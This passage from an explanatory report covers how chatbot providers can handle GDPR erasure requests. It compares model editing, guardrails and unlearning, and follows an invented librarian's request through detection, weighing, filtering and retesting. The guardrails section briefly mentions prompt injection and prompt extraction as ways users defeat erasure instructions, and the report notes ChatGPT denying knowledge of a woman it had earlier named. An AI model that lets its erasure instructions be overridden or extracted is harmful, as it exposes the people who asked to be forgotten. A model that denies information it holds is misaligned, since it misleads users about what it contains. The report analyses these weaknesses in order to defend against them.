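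These findings mean that a developer using approximate unlearning can report only which tests its model passed, because exact unlearning requires the model to match a retrained one in general, and no finite list of prompts can confirm that. The findings don't prove that approximate unlearning always fails.

### Model editing

Model editing changes a model's output about a particular fact. Zhang and colleagues class it as a band-aid because they describe it as leaving the original model unchanged and storing the modifications separately. That description fits only one of the two methods they cite, both by Mitchell and colleagues. The other, MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), uses small helper networks to turn a single correction into a change to the model's weights.

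SERAC, from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), matches the description. It leaves the original model unchanged and stores a list of corrections separately. A classifier checks whether each question falls under one of the corrections. If it does, a smaller second model answers using that correction. Otherwise, the original model answers.

SERAC leaves the personal data in the original weights, and its list of corrections is another record about the people who asked for erasure. MEND changes the weights, but it is designed to replace one answer with another. Xu and colleagues would count such an edit as removal only to the extent that someone has tested for traces of the old answer.

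Zhang and colleagues' main criticism of editing is that changing one fact may leave related knowledge unchanged. A model learns about Anna's health by predicting words in many separate passages, perhaps about her insulin pump or her clinic, and doesn't derive it all from a central entry for "Anna has diabetes". An edit targets one question and its close paraphrases, so it can change the diagnosis but leave the pump, from which anyone can guess the diagnosis. Even the edited fact can survive in other wordings, as "Trump" did in Nolte and colleagues' GPT-J experiment.

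Editing suits invented statements better than retraining does. When no training document contains the false claim, the developer has nothing to leave out in retraining, but an edit requires only the wrong answer and a replacement. If a chatbot kept accusing the same man of murder, an edit could target that accusation, though the developer would have to test many phrasings of the question.

### Guardrails

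A guardrail is an instruction or filter in the system around the model that blocks certain outputs. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated one by asking ChatGPT whether two people in a famous scandal had met. ChatGPT answered yes and gave the date, the place and further details. They then put an instruction before the same question. It listed two approved erasure requests, one about the relationship between these two people, and told ChatGPT to comply with the GDPR in its answer. ChatGPT apologised and declined to answer, citing the approved request.

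The instruction did not change the model's weights, so without it the model can give the first answer again. Zhang and colleagues therefore write that the data are "not actually removed" and that developers should not use the method as a comprehensive solution. The refusal also revealed that someone had asked for the removal of information about the relationship.

For larger numbers of requests, the researchers suggest storing them in an external database, from which the system could fetch the relevant ones. They also warn of prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the instruction, and prompt extraction, in which a user gets the chatbot to disclose it. Extraction would be particularly harmful here, because the instruction lists what people want forgotten. A separate filter that checks each answer keeps the list out of the prompt, but it must recognise people the answer describes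 without naming them. Guardrails don't help once a developer has published the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without them.

The advantage of a guardrail is speed. A developer can add one well within the GDPR's one-month deadline to filter the current model's output, and leave the document out of the next training run so that future weights aren't trained on it.

| Option | What it removes | Cost | Guarantee | Main failure |
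|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Nothing on request; it limits what a new model learns from each record | A weaker model that invents more | Mathematical limit per record | Protection weakens for people in many records |
| Exact unlearning | All influence of the listed documents | Partial or nearly full retraining, with preparation before the first run | Same result as a defined form of retraining | Scattered requests use up the savings, and unlisted copies remain |
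| Approximate unlearning | Some or all of the target's influence | Less computing than retraining, but possible damage to other knowledge | Generally none for large language models | The information may be recoverable |
| Model editing | One answer in the weights (MEND), or nothing from the weights (SERAC) | Low per edit, plus checks on other wordings | None | Related facts and other wordings survive |
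| Guardrails | Nothing from the model; they block some outputs | Low | None | Users can get around them, and the weights keep the data |

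## Handling a request from receipt to reply

Claire Morel, an invented person, is a school librarian in Nantes. Her bookshop went bankrupt in 2009. A regional newspaper reported it, and a few websites copied the report. She has found that a chatbot mentions the bankruptcy whenever anyone asks who she is. The statement is true, so a right to correction cannot help her. On 2 March she asks the provider to stop the chatbot from mentioning it.

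### Making the request

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have a procedure for such requests. Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone can fill in an online form, with or without an account. Claire must supply the details that appear in the answers, links to the chats, her reasons and proof of identity. Anthropic asks for her name, email address and details such as the prompt, a screenshot or the web addresses cited. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, she can choose "Report legal issue" below an answer or file a request in the help centre. Google mentions rights to object and to have inaccurate data corrected, but only the right to object fits her case.

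All three procedures rely on Claire to find the answers she objects to. French guidance allows this. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) gives the example of a developer that asks people for the prompts that reveal their data. The guidance is stricter about identity documents, which a controller may demand only if it reasonably doubts that the data belong to the applicant. OpenAI asks everyone for proof of identity. It could argue that a request from a stranger always raises that doubt, because without proof a rival could have someone's record suppressed.

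### Locating the data

Information about the bankruptcy could be in stored chats, the training set, live search results or the model's weights. The provider has to find out where it is, because each location needs a different remedy.

Requests to delete chats are the easiest to handle. In its *Europe privacy policy*, OpenAI promises to remove a deleted conversation within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons and for text it has already separated from the account to improve its models. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. The company refused 1.7% of them and took less than 72 hours on average to respond. Those figures don't show how OpenAI handles requests like Claire's, because they don't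 count removals from ChatGPT's answers separately.

A training set is harder to search, partly because its developer had no reason to label the people in it. The CNIL accepts that a developer may be unable to find a particular person in the data, and doesn't require developers to keep identifying details or old training data just to answer requests. But the developer must let the person provide information that helps locate their data. Claire can send the address of the newspaper page, and a developer that has indexed its sources by web address can look it up. She would also need to send the addresses of the copies.

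The provider can check whether live search is the source by asking her question with web access switched off. Search can also hide what a model has retained. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT stopped repeating its false murder story about the Norwegian man, and that noyb attributed this to the chatbot's internet access. The same model might still produce the story without that access.

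The model's weights remain to be checked, and asking the chatbot is a poor test of what they contain. In the 2023 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT by name about the woman it had brought up unprompted while formatting a text about someone else. It answered that it couldn't find any information about her and that she might be a private individual. They concluded that people cannot exercise their right of access by prompting. This one example shows that a denial doesn't prove the model has no information about a person, though it can't show how often such denials are wrong. OpenAI trains its models to avoid answering requests for private information, according to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, so ChatGPT may have given this answer even if it had information about her.

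### A test for links between people and facts

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measures the model's probabilities rather than its answers. The test takes a true sentence, such as "Claire Morel's occupation is librarian", and makes 100 alternatives by substituting other people's occupations. It then calculates the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for each sentence, which is lower when the model finds the sentence more probable.

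Some occupations are common enough to win whatever the name, and a French name may favour certain answers. Staufer corrects for this by repeating the calculation with a generic subject ("this person") and with scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". At the setting used in the study, the generic term cancels out of the formula, and the score for a person h and a value v is

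s(h, v) = average NLL(scrambled names, v) − NLL(h, v)

Suppose the sentence with "librarian" has an NLL of 20 with Claire's name and 24 with the scrambled names, while the sentence with "carpenter" has an NLL of 25 with her name and 25.5 with the scrambled names. The score is the difference, so "librarian" scores 4 and "carpenter" scores 0.5. If the true value scores highest, the test counts the fact as memorised.

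Staufer's dataset, WikiMem, has 5,650 sentence templates for 243 kinds of fact from the public database Wikidata, ranging from occupation to criminal convictions. The experiment used five kinds of fact: occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship. It tested 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, on facts about 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. Each fact appeared in 11 wordings.

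Meta's LLaMA 3.1 with eight billion parameters had an average memorisation rate of 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. By chance, a true value would rank ahead of 100 rivals about 1% of the time. These rates are strict because they count consistency across wordings, though the paper defines them both as the share of wordings that succeed and as a requirement that all 11 do. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for the well-known people rose above 80%.

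A model's size did not reliably predict how much it had memorised about people, so a provider has to test its own model. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA scored only 18.7% for lesser-known people. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had memorised nothing about 46 of those 100 people, compared with three for the smaller LLaMA.

Even the lesser-known people in this study had Wikidata entries, which Claire does not. A name also gives clues to someone's language or citizenship, and some may remain after its letters are scrambled, so a model can score highly by guessing. The same doubt applies to a later study of ordinary people. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o predicted 11 of 50 features with at least 60% accuracy. According to *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), these included gender, hair colour and languages, which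 a stranger could often guess from a name.

A bankruptcy is much harder to guess. Claire's provider could adapt the test by comparing "Claire Morel's bookshop closed because of bankruptcy" with versions that give the cause as a fire, a rent increase or her retirement. It should run the test with and without naming her town. The town distinguishes her from other people called Claire Morel, but Staufer found that adding true background facts lowered the measured rates in every model.

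If the tests are inconclusive, the CNIL recommends telling the requester that the model may have memorised their data. In *AI* (2025), it also announced PANAME, a project to build shared software that assesses whether a model processes personal data.

### Weighing the request

OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for using personal data in its training material. If Claire's provider does the same, she can object, and the provider may respond by citing compelling grounds for using the data or the exception for freedom of expression.

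OpenAI lists the factors it considers, including the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, its source and its effect on the person. Most of these factors favour Claire. She is a private individual, the bankruptcy is more than fifteen years old, and it has no bearing on her work in a school library. If she were opening a new shop and taking deposits from customers, OpenAI might decide differently, because it also considers whether information helps users assess someone's professional services.

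Her request may not succeed. Staufer cites figures showing that nearly half of delisting requests to Google fall into categories, such as professional information, with approval rates between 3.4% and 34.4%.

The free-expression argument against Claire is that a chatbot that leaves out true, published facts on request gives its users an incomplete picture, and they can't tell what is missing. That objection is serious when the person making the request holds power, but it is weak in Claire's case because the newspaper's article stays online for anyone with a reason to look for it.

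The CNIL also weighs the provider's costs. In one example, a public figure asks for erasure from a model that accurately describes public figures' functions. Because retraining is very expensive, the developer may in principle refuse. In a second example, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* (2025) had already said that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify a refusal.

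Article 17 contains no exception for cost. Cost is a good reason not to retrain a model for Claire alone, because the energy for training can cost several million dollars, as Nolte and colleagues note. It doesn't justify refusing her request altogether, because a filter is cheap. A filter would also be cheap for the public figure, so the public's interest in the information must decide that example.

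Ordinary controllers often handle this step badly. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 supervisory authorities collected answers from 764 organisations, about 56% of them public bodies. More than a dozen authorities reported problems with the exceptions. Some organisations applied them automatically, and some online publishers cited freedom of expression without documenting any balancing. The report also suggests that controllers could restrict their use of the data while they decide. For a chatbot, that would mean putting a temporary filter on the bankruptcy within the first days after the request.

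### Choosing a remedy

If the information about Claire's bankruptcy came from live search, the provider can exclude those pages when someone asks about her. If it came from the model's weights, the CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, provided the developer still has the training data. The developer can retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. Until then, or permanently if retraining would be disproportionate, it can filter the output. It must show that the filter is effective and robust, which the guidance defines as impossible to circumvent.

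The CNIL prefers filters based on general rules over a "blacklist" of people who have made requests. Software would detect personal data in an answer and mask it wherever the system isn't meant to provide such data. A general rule also protects people who haven't made a request, and it needs no list of names that could leak or that users could infer from what the chatbot refuses to answer.

This works well for telephone numbers and home addresses. It is harder to apply to Claire, because people expect a general chatbot to discuss the bankruptcies of well-known business owners. The provider would need a rule that recognises private individuals. It would probably have to fall back on a list entry that combines her name with Nantes or the bookshop, because blocking the name alone would affect every other Claire Morel.

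Zhang and colleagues doubted that such measures alone comply with the law. Their position is closer to the CNIL's than it looks, because their example was an instruction in the prompt, which would fail the CNIL's robustness test. They still disagree about a strong filter over unchanged weights, which the CNIL accepts when retraining is disproportionate. The CNIL's position is more practical, but every known filter can be circumvented, so a provider can meet its standard only if "robust" means resistant to reasonably likely attempts.

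OpenAI describes its remedy as preventing information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses, and does not promise to change the weights. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could only block certain prompts, according to heise online. In the murder case, noyb has asked for an order requiring OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model. The Irish authority had taken the lead in that case by June 2025, and noyb lists it as pending.

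The provider should also delete the newspaper report and its copies from the training set. Replacing Claire's name with a code would not be enough if the text still described the owner of a named bookshop in Nantes. The EDPB found that some organisations made the same mistake with ordinary databases, answering erasure requests with partial masking that left people identifiable.

### Testing again

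The provider should then test whether it can get the chatbot to reveal the bankruptcy. It can ask who Claire Morel is, who owned the bookshop, and which Nantes shops failed in 2009. It can repeat the questions in French and English, ask for the opening of the newspaper article, or give the chatbot an unrelated formatting task like the one in the Data61 paper. It should also ask about other people with her name, to check that the filter doesn't block answers about them.

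A chatbot can give many clean answers in testing and still sometimes reveal the bankruptcy. If it does so in 1% of its answers, 100 independent attempts will all come back clean about 37% of the time. The provider needs about 300 clean answers, with no failures, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and that result covers only the kinds of question it asked. The lenient count in Staufer's study is the relevant one for erasure, because a single wording that draws out the bankruptcy is enough to expose her.

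The provider can also run Staufer's probability test on the model without the filter. If bankruptcy still ranks first, the filter is only hiding it. A lower rank after retraining or unlearning would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the information was gone.

### Replying in time

The provider must tell Claire by 2 April what it has done, or by 2 June if it can justify an extension.

Zhang and colleagues argued that retraining takes longer than the law allows, citing the first LLaMA's training run, which lasted up to three months. Even if a provider started a similar run on the day Claire wrote, it would finish at about the extended deadline, with no time left to tune and test the new model.

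Periodic retraining doesn't solve this. Suppose training takes three months and a new run starts every six. If Claire's request arrives just after a run has started, she waits almost nine months for a model trained without the report, and the average wait is six. Periodic retraining spreads the cost of one run over many requests, but each person waits longer than they would with immediate retraining. The CNIL's solution for the wait is a filter, so until the new model is ready, the provider's compliance depends entirely on that filter. The new model must also start from scratch or from a checkpoint that predates the report.

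Ordinary databases have a similar problem with back-ups. Half of the authorities in the EDPB report raised concerns about them, and some organisations wait until a newer copy overwrites the old one. The EDPB accepts that altering a back-up may be unwise, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them to any system they restore. A model provider also needs to track requests and reapply them, because the newspaper page is still online and the next crawl will collect it again. The comparison is limited because a back-up normally sits unused, while old weights are used to answer questions every day. The report's main text does not discuss AI models, so it leaves open how long "undue delay" is for them.

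The CNIL recommends that the provider explain in its reply whether it took the request to concern the training data, the model or both. The provider should tell Claire that it has deleted the report from its training set, that a filter now blocks mentions of the bankruptcy, and that the current weights may still contain it. If the provider refuses any part of her request, it must give its reasons and tell her she can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court. The EDPB found that some organisations leave this out.
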